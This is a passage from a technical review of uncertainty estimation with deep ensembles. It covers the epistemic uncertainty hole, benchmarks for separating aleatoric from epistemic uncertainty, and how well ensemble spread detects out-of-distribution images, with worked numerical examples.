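Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, varied the size of the training set as well as the width. They expected the spread to fall with more data and rise with more parameters, since a larger model can fit the same data in more ways. On MNIST, the spread fell with both more data and more parameters. On CIFAR-10, neither trend was consistent. The spread was low for large networks trained on few images, where they had expected a peak, and they named this region the hole. Using larger networks did not reduce accuracy there, so overfitting does not explain the low spread.

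An ensemble of ten ResNet-18 networks, a standard image classifier, had the same problem. Above about 1,000 training images, the spread fell with more data, as expected. Below that, it rose with more data and was about the same on misclassified images as on correctly classified ones.

One possible cause is the networks' outputs before training. If these are near zero, each network gives every class about the same probability whatever its seed, so an untrained ensemble has almost no spread and its uncertainty counts as aleatoric. Fellaji and Pennerath trained for a fixed number of passes through the data, so networks trained on fewer images took fewer steps from this starting point. This would not by itself explain why the hole is deepest for large networks.

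The hole affects the detection of unfamiliar images. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and house numbers as the unfamiliar data, the AUROC was below 0.5 for large networks trained on few images and for small networks trained on many, so the spread tended to be larger on familiar images. Detection worked well for large networks with plenty of data.

### Has the uncertainty gone, or only the seed variance?

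Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues (2024), in *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty*, turn the two expectations into requirements for any measure of epistemic uncertainty. They prove that exact Bayesian mutual information meets the data requirement on average, since it can only fall when new examples are independent draws from the model. Deep ensembles sometimes violated this requirement and consistently violated the one on model size. The researchers attribute these failures to ensembles approximating the Bayesian posterior poorly, not to mutual information itself. They also propose a change to the training loss, discussed below with the other training methods.

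The requirement on model size is less convincing for wide networks. It is based on comparing a model with a smaller version of itself in which some weights are frozen. The usual scaling of wide networks divides each layer's output by the square root of its width, so doubling the width adds random units but shrinks the contribution of each. The prior variance K(x, x) and the Bayesian posterior variance then stay about the same. In the example with one training input, the posterior variance remains 0.75 at any width. Bayesian reasoning therefore gives no reason to expect the spread to keep growing with width or to vanish.

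If the spread measures only seed variance, it is easy to explain why it shrinks with width. A wider network has less kernel noise, so its predictions vary less across seeds, and its expected error falls by the same amount. Bias and data variance need not change. In the example, infinitely wide networks without function noise all predict 0.6 at x. If the true value is 1, they are all wrong by 0.4, but the spread is zero. If the spread were the whole epistemic uncertainty, these networks would have nothing left to learn at x.

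The spread that remains at infinite width is not a reliable measure of ignorance either, because its size depends on the initialization. Multiplying every starting function by 2 while keeping Θ the same leaves the mean prediction Q(x)Y unchanged and quadruples the variance, from 0.79 to 3.16. Bayesian models also need a prior scale, but a user can set it by asking how much the true function is likely to vary, and few people choose a network's initialization that way.

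These changes affect the ranking of inputs less than the size of the spread. In the MNIST experiment, a mutual information cutoff of 0.15 lies between the averages for digits and clothing at a width factor of 1, but above both at a factor of 128. A user who replaces the small networks with larger ones and keeps the old cutoff would miss most of the clothing, even though the larger ensemble separates the two kinds of image slightly better. A new cutoff would fix this, but it would not help in the hole, because the ranking there is wrong.

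## Whether the two estimates can be told apart in practice

Users split uncertainty into epistemic and aleatoric parts to choose a remedy. In *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024) give the example of a classifier that is unsure about a photograph. If the object is clearly visible but unfamiliar, the uncertainty is epistemic, and a person or a better model may recognise the object. If something hides the object, the uncertainty is aleatoric, and the remedy is to take another photograph.

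### What a test of the split requires

Each estimate has to change with its own kind of uncertainty, which De Jong and colleagues call consistency, and stay level when the other kind changes, which they call orthogonality. Adding noise to the labels should raise only the aleatoric estimate, and shrinking the training set should raise only the epistemic one.

Consistency alone doesn't show that the two estimates measure different things. If a user reported total uncertainty as both the aleatoric and the epistemic estimate, it would pass both consistency checks, because it rises with label noise and with a lack of data.

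Orthogonality applies only when the experimenter changes one kind of uncertainty and holds the other fixed. In ordinary datasets the two kinds often occur together, because ambiguous inputs also tend to be rare, so even perfect estimates would be correlated.

Nobody can observe the true uncertainties of a real dataset, so experimenters manipulate them. To add aleatoric uncertainty, de Jong and colleagues shuffled between 0% and 100% of the training labels, in steps of 10%. To add epistemic uncertainty, they trained on as little as 1% of the data. They trained for proportionally more epochs on the smaller sets, because underfitting would otherwise show up as aleatoric uncertainty in the network's estimates. The drop in accuracy shows how much uncertainty each change added.

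Other tests use repeated human labels. Several people have labelled each test image in ImageNet and CIFAR-10, and the entropy of their votes is taken as the true aleatoric uncertainty. De Jong and colleagues object that people may also disagree because an image is hard to judge, as when they label the emotion on a face. Some of that disagreement would disappear with more skill, so that part is epistemic.

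Dirty-MNIST, which *Uncertainty-Preserving QBNNs* (2025) describes as the main community standard, combines clean digits, deliberately ambiguous digits and photographs of clothing. The networks train on both kinds of digit, so the aleatoric estimate should separate ambiguous digits from clean ones, and the epistemic estimate should separate clothing from all digits. Neither comparison shows whether the aleatoric estimate stays low on clothing. Experimenters can also hold out a class during training and look for high epistemic estimates on it, but de Jong and colleagues leave this test out of their score because the aleatoric estimate detected the missing class about as well as the epistemic estimate did.

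### The benchmark of nineteen methods

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, compared nineteen methods on thirteen tasks, including detecting corrupted images, matching human disagreement and predicting the network's own errors. They trained a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on ImageNet, where they dropped one method that was unstable at that scale. They tuned each method on validation data and ran its best settings with five seeds. The deep ensemble had five members.

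Twelve of the methods supply a distribution over class probabilities, from which one can compute average entropy and mutual information. Mucsányi and colleagues ranked the test images by each estimate and computed the correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 when the orders are identical. The correlation was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods on ImageNet, and at least 0.88 for eleven of them on CIFAR-10. The decomposition based on proper scoring rules gave similar results, and adding corrupted images barely lowered the correlations on ImageNet.

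Some correlation is unavoidable because ImageNet contains few ambiguous photographs to learn from. To estimate how much, Mucsányi and colleagues correlated the entropy of the human votes with each method's generalised variance and found at most 0.45. This is probably too low, because votes from a limited number of people measure ambiguity imperfectly, which weakens the correlation. If the votes correlated at 0.7 with the true ambiguity, the corrected figure would be about 0.64. That is still below 0.78, so shared causes in the data are unlikely to explain all of the correlation.

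The benchmark also varied the size of the CIFAR-10 training set. The table gives the deep ensemble's average estimates on the test images.

| Share of training data | Aleatoric estimate | Epistemic estimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.235 | 0.161 | 0.396 |
| 50% | 0.103 | 0.062 | 0.165 |
| 100% | 0.084 | 0.037 | 0.121 |

When the ensemble was trained on 10% of the data, 59% of its uncertainty was classed as irreducible. Training on the full set removed almost two thirds of that supposedly irreducible part. Total uncertainty fell by 0.275, far more than the 0.161 classed as epistemic.

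Two unrelated methods gave less correlated estimates. The Mahalanobis method measures how far an input's hidden features lie from the average features of each class, and its score had a rank correlation of only 0.15 with the entropy of a single ordinary network. Since a random number would have an even lower correlation, this result is meaningful only because the Mahalanobis score also detected corrupted images well, which Mucsányi and colleagues had specifically trained it to do.

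### Why the estimates move together

Mucsányi and colleagues suspect that the correlation arises because both estimates come from the same logits, the numbers a classifier converts into probabilities with the softmax function. With two classes, a single logit z is enough, and the probability of "yes" is p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). A change in z moves p a lot near 0.5, where the prediction is uncertain, and very little near 0 or 1, where it is confident.

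Suppose that the members' logits at an input have variance τ². If the disagreement is small, the variance of p is about p²(1 − p)²τ². Dividing this by 2p(1 − p) gives the approximate mutual information for two classes:

mutual information ≈ ½ p(1 − p) τ²

The average entropy also depends mainly on p. Both estimates are highest at p = 0.5 and fall towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1. If τ² were the same for every input, the members' logits would disagree equally on ambiguous and clear inputs, but the two estimates would still rank all inputs identically.

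For example, two members might have logits 0.5 above and 0.5 below their average. If that average is 0, the aleatoric estimate is 0.66 nats and the epistemic estimate is 0.030 nats. If the average is 4.6, which corresponds to a probability of 0.99, the estimates are 0.060 and 0.0012 nats. The logits differ by the same amount in both cases, but the epistemic estimate is about 25 times smaller in the second.

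The positive relationship between the two estimates reverses near maximum entropy, because their sum cannot exceed log K. De Jong and colleagues show this on a toy problem in which two classes overlap on one side of the input space. Beyond the training data on that side, the network gave a high aleatoric estimate and almost no epistemic uncertainty, although the inputs were just as unfamiliar as those on the other side. With ImageNet's thousand classes, the sum for most photographs is probably far enough below the limit for the positive relationship to dominate.

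Another approach gives each network an extra output for the variance of its logits, which becomes the aleatoric estimate. *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2022) extended this approach from dropout, which randomly switches off units, to deep ensembles and other methods. The approach still failed to separate the two estimates in de Jong and colleagues' label-noise test on CIFAR-10, where the ensemble's epistemic estimate had a correlation of 0.996 with the loss of accuracy, instead of the ideal zero.

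### Controlled tests since the benchmark

De Jong and colleagues revised their study in February 2026 and added ImageNet. Their table for deep ensembles gives the correlation of average entropy and of mutual information with the network's error rate as they removed data or added label noise. A negative value means the estimate fell as the error rate rose.

| Dataset | Aleatoric, more label noise | Epistemic, less data | Aleatoric, less data | Epistemic, more label noise |
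|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.927 | 0.958 | −0.902 | 0.312 |
| Clothing photographs | 0.991 | 0.996 | −0.763 | 0.561 |
| Wine measurements | 0.960 | 0.928 | −0.842 | 0.700 |
| Brain signals | 0.996 | 0.976 | −0.965 | 0.932 |
| ImageNet (sign not reported) | 0.999 | 0.974 | 0.947 | 0.015 |

On every dataset, each estimate changes with the kind of uncertainty it is meant to measure. But the epistemic estimate also changes with label noise on every dataset except ImageNet, and the aleatoric estimate changes with the amount of data on all of them. De Jong and colleagues call deep ensembles the best method overall, but Flipout, which samples some of a network's weights from a learned distribution, did better on their combined score averaged over the four smaller datasets (0.363 against 0.434, where lower is better).

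The ImageNet result rests on one run of three-member ensembles at four settings per experiment. If an estimate fluctuated at random, a correlation computed from four points would be equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. A correlation near zero could also mean that the estimate rose and then fell. De Jong and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 that using four settings changed the combined score by only about 0.05, but this is less reassuring about a single correlation than about the score.

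This study and the benchmark also measure different things. De Jong and colleagues average over the test set and compare training conditions, while Mucsányi and colleagues compare individual images under one condition. An epistemic estimate can have the right average at every noise level and still rank the images almost exactly as the aleatoric estimate does. De Jong and colleagues acknowledge that good results across a dataset do not guarantee a valid split for individual inputs.

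De Jong and colleagues' aleatoric estimate rose with more data, whereas in the benchmark it fell. The training schedule may explain this. On 1% of the data, they trained for 100 times as many passes, so the ensemble members could memorise the labels and become certain. When the researchers kept the number of passes fixed on a toy problem, small datasets gave high aleatoric estimates instead. The estimate seems to depend on how certain training has made the members, as well as on how noisy the labels are.

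Pretraining also affects whether the two estimates can be told apart. De Jong and colleagues fine-tuned three networks on CIFAR-10 from the same pretrained weights. The epistemic estimate was very small, and both unwanted correlations were above 0.9. Mucsányi and colleagues also started their ImageNet networks from the same pretrained weights, so part of their ImageNet result may not carry over to ensembles trained from scratch. Their CIFAR-10 result does not depend on pretraining.

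*JUCAL* (2026) reports a more favourable test of a method that calibrates the two estimates together. With more training data, the epistemic estimate fell substantially on all six datasets for the larger ensemble and on five of six for the smaller one, while the aleatoric estimate usually did not fall systematically. This suggests that calibration may reduce the aleatoric estimate's dependence on dataset size, but it does not show how either estimate responds to label noise.

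A correlation does not show how large a leak is. An epistemic estimate that rises from 0.100 to 0.101 in step with the error rate has a correlation of 1 with it, although no user would notice the change. *Not Just How Much, But Where* proposes dividing the percentage rise in the epistemic estimate by the percentage rise in the aleatoric one as the experimenter corrupts 10% to 50% of the labels. It treats values above 0.3 as substantial contamination. The same kind of ratio for the opposite leak in the benchmark is 0.83, since the aleatoric estimate fell by 64% while the epistemic one fell by 77%.

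Whether the epistemic estimate should be unaffected by label noise depends on the loss. Suppose the probability of "yes" at one input is estimated from 100 independent labels. The variance of the estimate is p(1 − p)/100, which is 0.0009 if p = 0.9 and 0.0025 if p = 0.5. Measured by variance, then, noisier labels leave more uncertainty about p. But the mutual information is about 1/200, or 0.005 nats, in both cases. On ImageNet, the variance among members had a correlation of 0.635 with label noise, compared with 0.015 for mutual information. The variance may therefore have scored worse on the test even though it was behaving correctly.

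### Reducible by what, and for which decision

The two groups also define epistemic uncertainty differently. For de Jong and colleagues, it is the gap between the trained model and the true function, which includes bias. Mucsányi and colleagues define it as the variation of predictions over training sets and list bias separately. In the invented regression example, the squared bias of 9 counts as epistemic under the first definition but not the second. Jiménez and colleagues cite Kirchhof and co-authors (2025) for the claim that the definitions and the principles behind the decompositions can contradict one another, and Smith and co-authors (2024) for the claim that the decompositions are theoretically dubious.

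The trouble comes partly from the word "reducible", which doesn't specify whether more data, a better model or an extra measurement would reduce the uncertainty. De Jong and colleagues point out that people who use a decision-support system often have information that the model lacks. A doctor who has examined the patient may be able to settle a case that the model classifies as pure chance, so the rule of passing only epistemic cases to a person can fail even if the split is accurate.

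The correlation between the two estimates matters little for some decisions. A user who wants to set aside the photographs that a network is most likely to get wrong needs only a ranking, and either estimate may give a good one. On ImageNet, the rankings from most methods in the benchmark had a correlation of about 0.8 or more with the generalised bias, which the spread does not measure directly. But most methods also predicted errors about as well as a single ordinary network, with AUROCs within 0.014 of that network's, so splitting the uncertainty adds little to this task.

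Mucsányi and colleagues conclude that there is no general-purpose uncertainty estimate and that users should choose one for the task at hand. Rescaling a single network's logits on validation data greatly improved its calibration but left it no better at ranking its errors. Evidential networks, which output a distribution over class probabilities directly, ranked their own errors best, but they lost this advantage when the task was to abstain on difficult images and classify the rest, because they were less accurate. Results on one dataset also did not reliably predict results on another. On nine of the thirteen tasks, the rank correlation between the methods' performance on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet was below 0.5.

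Separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty matters most when a user is deciding whether to pay for more labels, but that is also when the aleatoric estimate is least trustworthy. A more direct check is to train once on half the data and once on all of it, then compare the losses on held-out examples. This measures the benefit of more data without separating the two kinds of uncertainty. Because the result is an average, it cannot show which inputs most need new labels.

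## Ensemble spread as a detector of unfamiliar inputs

A classifier can only choose among its training classes, so a network trained to sort pictures into cats and dogs will call an aeroplane a cat or a dog, sometimes with high confidence. Researchers call inputs like the aeroplane out-of-distribution (OOD), and many use ensemble spread to detect them. Detection only requires the spread to be larger on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones. The spread does not have to be the right size or separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty cleanly.

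The usual argument is that ensemble members agree near the training data because they fit the same labels. Elsewhere nothing forces them to agree, so their predictions should differ from seed to seed. Xia and Bouganis (2022) point out in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that researchers have mostly demonstrated this on toy problems with few input dimensions. The evidence from image classifiers is much less favourable and depends on why the input is unfamiliar.

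Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, distinguish covariate shifts from semantic shifts. A covariate shift changes the inputs but leaves the labels valid, as when a classifier trained on photographs is given a noisy photograph or a cartoon of a cat. A semantic shift introduces new classes, such as aeroplanes. The classifier may still be right after a covariate shift, but it has no correct label for an input from a new class.

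### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A detector gives each input a score and flags the input if the score reaches a threshold. Mutual information and summed variance are scores based on spread. Other common scores are the entropy of the averaged prediction, the average member entropy, and the top-class confidence, which is the largest class probability (a low value indicates an unfamiliar input). These three scores also work for a single network.

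The energy score uses the logits vₖ directly:

energy = −log Σ exp(vₖ)

High energy indicates an unfamiliar input. Energy retains the overall size of the logits, which the softmax function discards. With two classes, logits of 5 and 5 give the same probabilities as logits of 0 and 0, one half each, but the energies are −5.7 and −0.7.

Users usually have to set the threshold without examples of the unfamiliar inputs, because they don't know what those inputs will be. A common choice is the threshold at which the detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs. The FPR95, or false positive rate at 95%, is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector accepts at that threshold, so lower is better. The AUROC is the probability that a random unfamiliar input scores higher than a random familiar one, so it doesn't depend on the threshold.

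Suppose 20 familiar photographs have scores of 1, 2, 3, ..., 20, and four unfamiliar ones have scores of 5.5, 15.5, 30 and 40. Accepting only scores below 20 lets in 19 of the familiar photographs and two of the unfamiliar ones, so the FPR95 is 50%. The unfamiliar photograph has the higher score in 5 + 15 + 20 + 20 = 60 of the 80 pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar photograph, so the AUROC is 0.75.

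Now suppose the two highest-scoring familiar photographs are ambiguous and score 35 and 36 instead of 19 and 20. The threshold must rise to 36, so the detector accepts three of the four unfamiliar photographs and the FPR95 becomes 75%. The AUROC falls only from 0.75 to 0.725. The FPR95 therefore depends heavily on the few familiar inputs with the highest scores.

Neither metric accounts for how rare unfamiliar inputs are. If 100 of 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar and the FPR95 is 50%, the detector flags 50 of them along with 495 familiar inputs, so only about one flag in eleven is correct.

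### Shifted images of known classes

The reputation of deep ensembles on unfamiliar data comes largely from *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, a 2019 comparison by Yaniv Ovadia and co-authors. According to *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022), the comparison found that deep ensembles kept their accuracy and calibration better than other methods when the data shifted. Later researchers often attributed this to disagreement among the members. But the 2019 result concerns how well the ensemble predicts, and an ensemble could predict better on shifted data without its spread responding to the shift.

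Abe and colleagues tested whether ensemble spread responds to unfamiliar inputs. They trained five copies each of ten network architectures on CIFAR-10 and of three architectures on ImageNet, and built ensembles of four or five members. Their shifted data included CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, which are new test sets collected by following the original procedures. It also included CINIC-10, which has the same classes as CIFAR-10 but takes its images from ImageNet, and CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, which apply effects such as blur and fog to the original test images. All of these images still belong to the original classes.

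Abe and colleagues used the Brier-score version of the uncertainty decomposition, which separates summed variance from average member uncertainty (1 minus the sum of a member's squared class probabilities). The spread was larger on the shifted images than on the familiar ones, as earlier studies had found. But the members were also less certain on the shifted images, and a member's uncertainty can be computed without an ensemble. If the spread adds information about the shift beyond member uncertainty, then among images with the same member uncertainty, the shifted ones should have more spread.

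At each level of member uncertainty, the average spread was almost the same on familiar and shifted images. The difference was around 1% in the main examples, which compare CIFAR-10 with CINIC-10 and ImageNet with ImageNetV2.

The average spread can still be higher on shifted images, as an invented example shows. Suppose the spread averages 0.02 on images with low member uncertainty and 0.10 on images with high member uncertainty, whether or not the images are shifted. If 10% of the familiar images and 40% of the shifted ones have high member uncertainty, the average spread is 0.028 on the familiar images and 0.052 on the shifted ones. The spread nearly doubles only because more of the shifted images have high member uncertainty. If the whole distribution of the spread at each level of member uncertainty is the same for both groups, adding the spread to a detector that already uses member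 uncertainty cannot improve it.

To check the result across all the networks, Abe and colleagues fitted a curve of spread against member uncertainty to each dataset and measured the percentage difference between the curves. They then pooled the familiar and shifted images, shuffled them 100 times and recomputed the difference each time to see how large a difference chance alone would produce. In many cases the real difference was not significant. The exceptions, which included a DenseNet-169 ensemble on images with the strongest random noise, followed no consistent pattern across networks and datasets. The curves matched most closely on the natural shifts, to which Abe and colleagues give more weight.

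The softmax function probably explains part of this, because it makes the spread depend on the predicted probability. The result suggests that the logits vary about as much on a shifted image as on a familiar image that is equally unclear.

A Gaussian process, for which exact Bayesian inference is possible, passes the test that the ensembles failed. Abe and colleagues fitted one to 25 points with inputs between 0 and 5, and found that its posterior variance was much larger between −5 and 0, even among inputs with the same noise variance. They conclude that ensemble members should not be treated as samples from a true Bayesian posterior. The comparison is not exact, because the Gaussian process was given the noise variance, while a classifier has to learn its uncertainty and may become less certain on unfamiliar images. Holding member uncertainty fixed therefore removes some of the ensemble's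 response to unfamiliar images, but only the part that a single network also shows.

### What a larger network gains

To find out what the spread does measure, Abe and colleagues also compared the improvement from averaging the members with the improvement from using a larger network. They used the improvement from averaging because, for the Brier score, it equals the summed variance.

An ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks and a single wider network matched to it both had Brier scores of about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and about 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1. Their per-image improvements over a single ResNet-18 had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1, so the ensemble and the wider network mostly helped on the same images. A second pair, with an ensemble of a different architecture and CINIC-10 as the shifted data, gave a similar result.

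Part of this correlation is built in, because both improvements are measured from the same starting network. If the three scores were unrelated and equally variable, the improvements would still have a correlation of 0.5. But Abe and colleagues also found that two ensembles, or two single networks, with matching performance were no more alike than the ensemble and the larger network. They conclude that the spread estimates how much extra capacity would help, a link that later theory of random-feature models tried to prove.

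This comparison also changes how to interpret the advantage that Ovadia and co-authors reported. Among single networks, accuracy on familiar data largely predicts accuracy on shifted data. Abe and colleagues plotted this relationship for 137 CIFAR-10 and 78 ImageNet networks, all of them existing models, and for ensembles of them. The ensembles fell on the same line as the single networks, so they beat their members on shifted data by about as much as their better accuracy on familiar data would predict. Mixing architectures within an ensemble did not change this result.

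The same was true of log loss and the Brier score. The evidence on calibration is weaker, because on ImageNet the calibration error on familiar data explained only 11% of the variation in calibration error on shifted data. Abe and colleagues still recommend ensembles as a reliable way to improve a network, since training one larger network to match an ensemble isn't always easy, but they found no other reason to prefer ensembles.

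### Images of unknown classes

To study semantic shifts, Xia and Bouganis trained five ResNet-50 networks on 200 ImageNet classes and tested them on nine sets of images from outside those classes. The sets include related ImageNet classes, wildlife photographs from iNaturalist, textures, medical images and random noise. The table gives the averages over all nine sets and the FPR95 on two individual sets.

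| Score | Mean AUROC, nine sets | Mean FPR95, nine sets | FPR95, iNaturalist | FPR95, related classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, one network | 0.860 | 62% | 59% | 82% |
| Energy, one network | 0.886 | 48% | 46% | 83% |
| Mutual information, ensemble | 0.835 | 79% | 90% | 84% |
| Entropy of averaged prediction | 0.882 | 58% | 57% | 81% |
| Average member entropy | 0.881 | 57% | 52% | 80% |
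| Average member energy | 0.902 | 43% | 40% | 80% |

Mutual information was the worst score in every column, behind even the entropy of one network. Xia and Bouganis describe it as 30 to 40% worse on some sets, meaning percentage points. On iNaturalist, the detector accepted 90% of the unfamiliar photographs instead of 59%. The AUROC there fell less, from 0.896 to 0.820, so mutual information still ranked the photographs far better than chance. As in the example with 20 photographs, a minority of familiar images with high scores can raise the threshold and let most of the unfamiliar ones through.

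Mutual information is large only when members disagree confidently. Suppose four of five members give a familiar animal a 0.95 probability of being a cat rather than a dog, and the fifth gives it 0.5. The mutual information is 0.11 nats and the average member entropy is 0.30. If all five members respond to a photograph of an unknown plant by spreading their probability evenly over 20 classes, the average member entropy is 3.0 nats, but the mutual information is zero. Mutual information therefore ranks the plant as more familiar than the animal, while average entropy ranks them correctly.

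Xia and Bouganis found that many of the unfamiliar images had high average member entropy and low mutual information. At a given average entropy, the distribution of mutual information was similar for familiar and unfamiliar images, which agrees with what Abe and colleagues found for shifted images. The textures were a partial exception. Their mutual information was slightly higher, and the entropy of the averaged prediction, which includes mutual information, detected them better than average member entropy did.

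Mutual information was the best measure on only one dataset, ImageNet-O, whose creators chose images that a trained network misclassifies with high confidence. Average entropy detects such images poorly because each member's prediction has low entropy. Xia and Bouganis suggest that confident members can also disagree more. The spread may therefore be most useful on inputs that a single network misclassifies with high confidence, provided that different members make different mistakes.

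### Why ensembles still detect well

Although mutual information did badly, the ensemble's other scores beat the same scores from one network. Xia and Bouganis explain this by treating detection as a classification task with two classes, familiar and unfamiliar. Each member is then a detector that makes some errors because of its seed, and averaging the members' scores cancels part of those errors. The ensemble improves detection for the same reason that it improves ordinary classification, without measuring disagreement.

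An inequality supports averaging the members' scores. If each member's score is rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 and treated as the probability that an input is unfamiliar, the log loss of the averaged probability is never higher than the members' average log loss. For example, if two members give an unfamiliar image probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, their average is 0.6 and its loss is 0.51 nats, while the members' losses average 0.65. The inequality does not guarantee a better AUROC, and it compares the ensemble with the average member rather than the best one.

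Suppose that scores average 0 on familiar images and 1.5 on unfamiliar ones, and that each score varies around its average because of two independent Gaussian parts, each with variance 1. One part is the same for every member, perhaps because the image is hard to recognise, and the other depends on the seed. A single network then has an AUROC of 0.77. Averaging five networks cuts the variance of the seed part to 0.2 and raises the AUROC to 0.83. With unlimited members it would reach only 0.86, because averaging cannot remove errors that all members share.

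Real detectors vary with the seed. On the random-noise images, the FPR95 for a single network's entropy averaged 65% over the five seeds, with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points.

This explanation implies that a better score should also give a better ensemble, and averaging the members' energies did produce the best overall results. The choice of score mattered more than the number of networks. One network with the energy score had a mean FPR95 of 48%, about ten points lower than five networks with either entropy score. Averaging the energies of five networks lowered it by another four points. On the related ImageNet classes, however, energy had a lower AUROC than entropy, both for one network (0.760 against 0.782) and for the ensemble (0.776 against 0.798).

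### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies report better results for mutual information, but they test it differently. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, trained ensembles of ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested three measures of spread on other image datasets. Mutual information had the highest AUROC each time.

| Unfamiliar images | Mutual information | Summed variance | Spread from zero-one loss |
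|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.860 | 0.852 | 0.762 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 0.856 | 0.846 | 0.758 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.872 | 0.868 | 0.776 |

The measure from zero-one loss, which counts only whether the chosen class is right, is zero whenever all members choose the same class, however much their confidence differs. Hofman and colleagues suggest that mutual information does best because log loss penalises overconfident predictions. They also caution that the ranking may depend on the kind of shift. These results do not contradict Xia and Bouganis, because the comparison covers only measures of spread, not entropy or a single network.

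*Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) compares mutual information with entropy, using CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data. It reports that mutual information is the more informative score for detecting unfamiliar images. For a deep ensemble, it reports average mutual information 3.2 times as high on unfamiliar images as on familiar ones, and for a kind of ensemble that uses fewer computing resources, 3.4 times as high.

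Such ratios can mislead because a few very high scores can raise the average without separating the groups better. *Not Just How Much, But Where* trained a five-member ensemble on intensive-care records and tried to detect the records of newborns. Summed variance was 2.72 times as high on the newborns and mutual information only 2.32 times as high, but their AUROCs were almost equal, at 0.750 and 0.752. Both beat top-class confidence, which had an AUROC of 0.701, so spread seems to have helped on this task. However, the result comes from one ensemble, with no estimate of how much it would vary across seeds.

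Together, the studies suggest that spread is more useful on small problems with few classes than at the scale of ImageNet. They use different datasets and networks and compare spread with different scores, so the number of classes may not be the cause.

Detecting unfamiliar inputs also gets confused with abstaining on inputs the model is likely to get wrong. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) calibrates the probabilities of each of five networks, then uses the networks' mutual information to decide when to withhold an automated assessment of a scan. It treats mutual information as a stand-in for epistemic uncertainty rather than a full separation of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty.

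Hofman and colleagues prove that the best way to abstain is to reject the inputs with the highest expected loss first, and an ensemble estimates expected loss by its total uncertainty. If all five networks give a scan a 0.5 probability of showing a malignant nodule, their mutual information is zero, so a rule based on it alone would keep a prediction no better than a coin flip. Mutual information is a suitable score only if the purpose is to catch unfamiliar scans and another rule catches the ambiguous ones.

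### Uncertainty about the label and unfamiliarity

Li and colleagues argue that this approach confuses two questions. A classifier's uncertainty is about which of its classes an input belongs to, while detection is about whether the input comes from a different source. A classifier can therefore be uncertain about a familiar input and confident about an unfamiliar one.

Familiar inputs can have uncertain labels. For example, many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so more than one label is correct. Li and colleagues found that single networks were much less certain on these photographs than on the rest of ImageNet. When they tried to separate these multi-object photographs from photographs of unknown classes, the AUROC was only about 0.6.

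Unfamiliar inputs can also receive confident labels. Across 14 networks trained on ImageNet, scores based on the networks' outputs, including entropy and energy, had an average FPR95 above 60%. On images of striped textures, detection was close to chance.

Li and colleagues also tested a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. The FPR95 was above 92% on two unfamiliar collections of sentence pairs. One uses the same three labels as the training data, so the model's confident answers there may be right. Li and colleagues make a similar point about covariate shifts in general. Users often want a model to handle images from another hospital's scanner, and engineers design networks so that such changes affect predictions as little as possible. A low score on a shifted input of a known class may mean that the design has worked.

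New classes are harder to detect, because a classifier learns only the features that separate its training classes. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost completely with the cats', and a detector based on distance in feature space had an AUROC of 0.537. Gillis and Trappenberg rate several distance-based, single-network methods among the best detectors, with much less computation than an ensemble, but distance can't separate two groups whose features coincide. An ensemble probably has the same weakness. If training doesn't lead any member to learn the difference between dogs and cats, all of them may classify a dog as a cat.

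Li and colleagues extend the argument to epistemic uncertainty, which they say cannot measure unfamiliarity. They argue that with unlimited familiar data, a Bayesian model becomes certain of its parameters and its epistemic uncertainty vanishes, even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. To illustrate this, they fitted a Bayesian final layer to fixed features from a network trained on ImageNet, using aeroplanes, dogs and trucks as the classes. As the training data grew, the model got worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs and its performance approached that of an ordinary network.

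The experiment supports the argument for this model but is weaker evidence about deep ensembles. A final layer on fixed features has relatively few weights, and familiar examples can determine all of them. In a full network, some weights may matter only for inputs unlike the training data, and no number of familiar examples would determine those. In Fellaji and Pennerath's experiments on CIFAR-10, large networks detected house numbers well with plenty of training data and worse than chance with little, contrary to Li and colleagues' prediction.

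Label uncertainty and unfamiliarity are different regardless of that limit. Spread measures how much the members disagree about labels, so it can detect an unfamiliar input only if they happen to label it differently.

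## Why ensemble members agree far from the training data

Ensemble members that fit the same labels often make the same mistake far from the training data, because networks of the same kind extend their predictions beyond the data in the same simple way. This weakens the usual argument for ensembles, which is that nothing forces the members to agree where there are no labels.

### Every network ends in a straight line

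A ReLU unit outputs either zero or a linear function of its input. As long as the same units stay on, the whole network is linear, apart from a constant. Take a small network with one input t:

g(t) = 3 + 2 max(0, t) − 3 max(0, t − 1)

Below t = 0, both units are off and the prediction is 3. Between 0 and 1 the prediction is 3 + 2t, and above 1 it is 6 − t. No unit switches on or off beyond t = 1, so the slope stays at −1 for all larger t.

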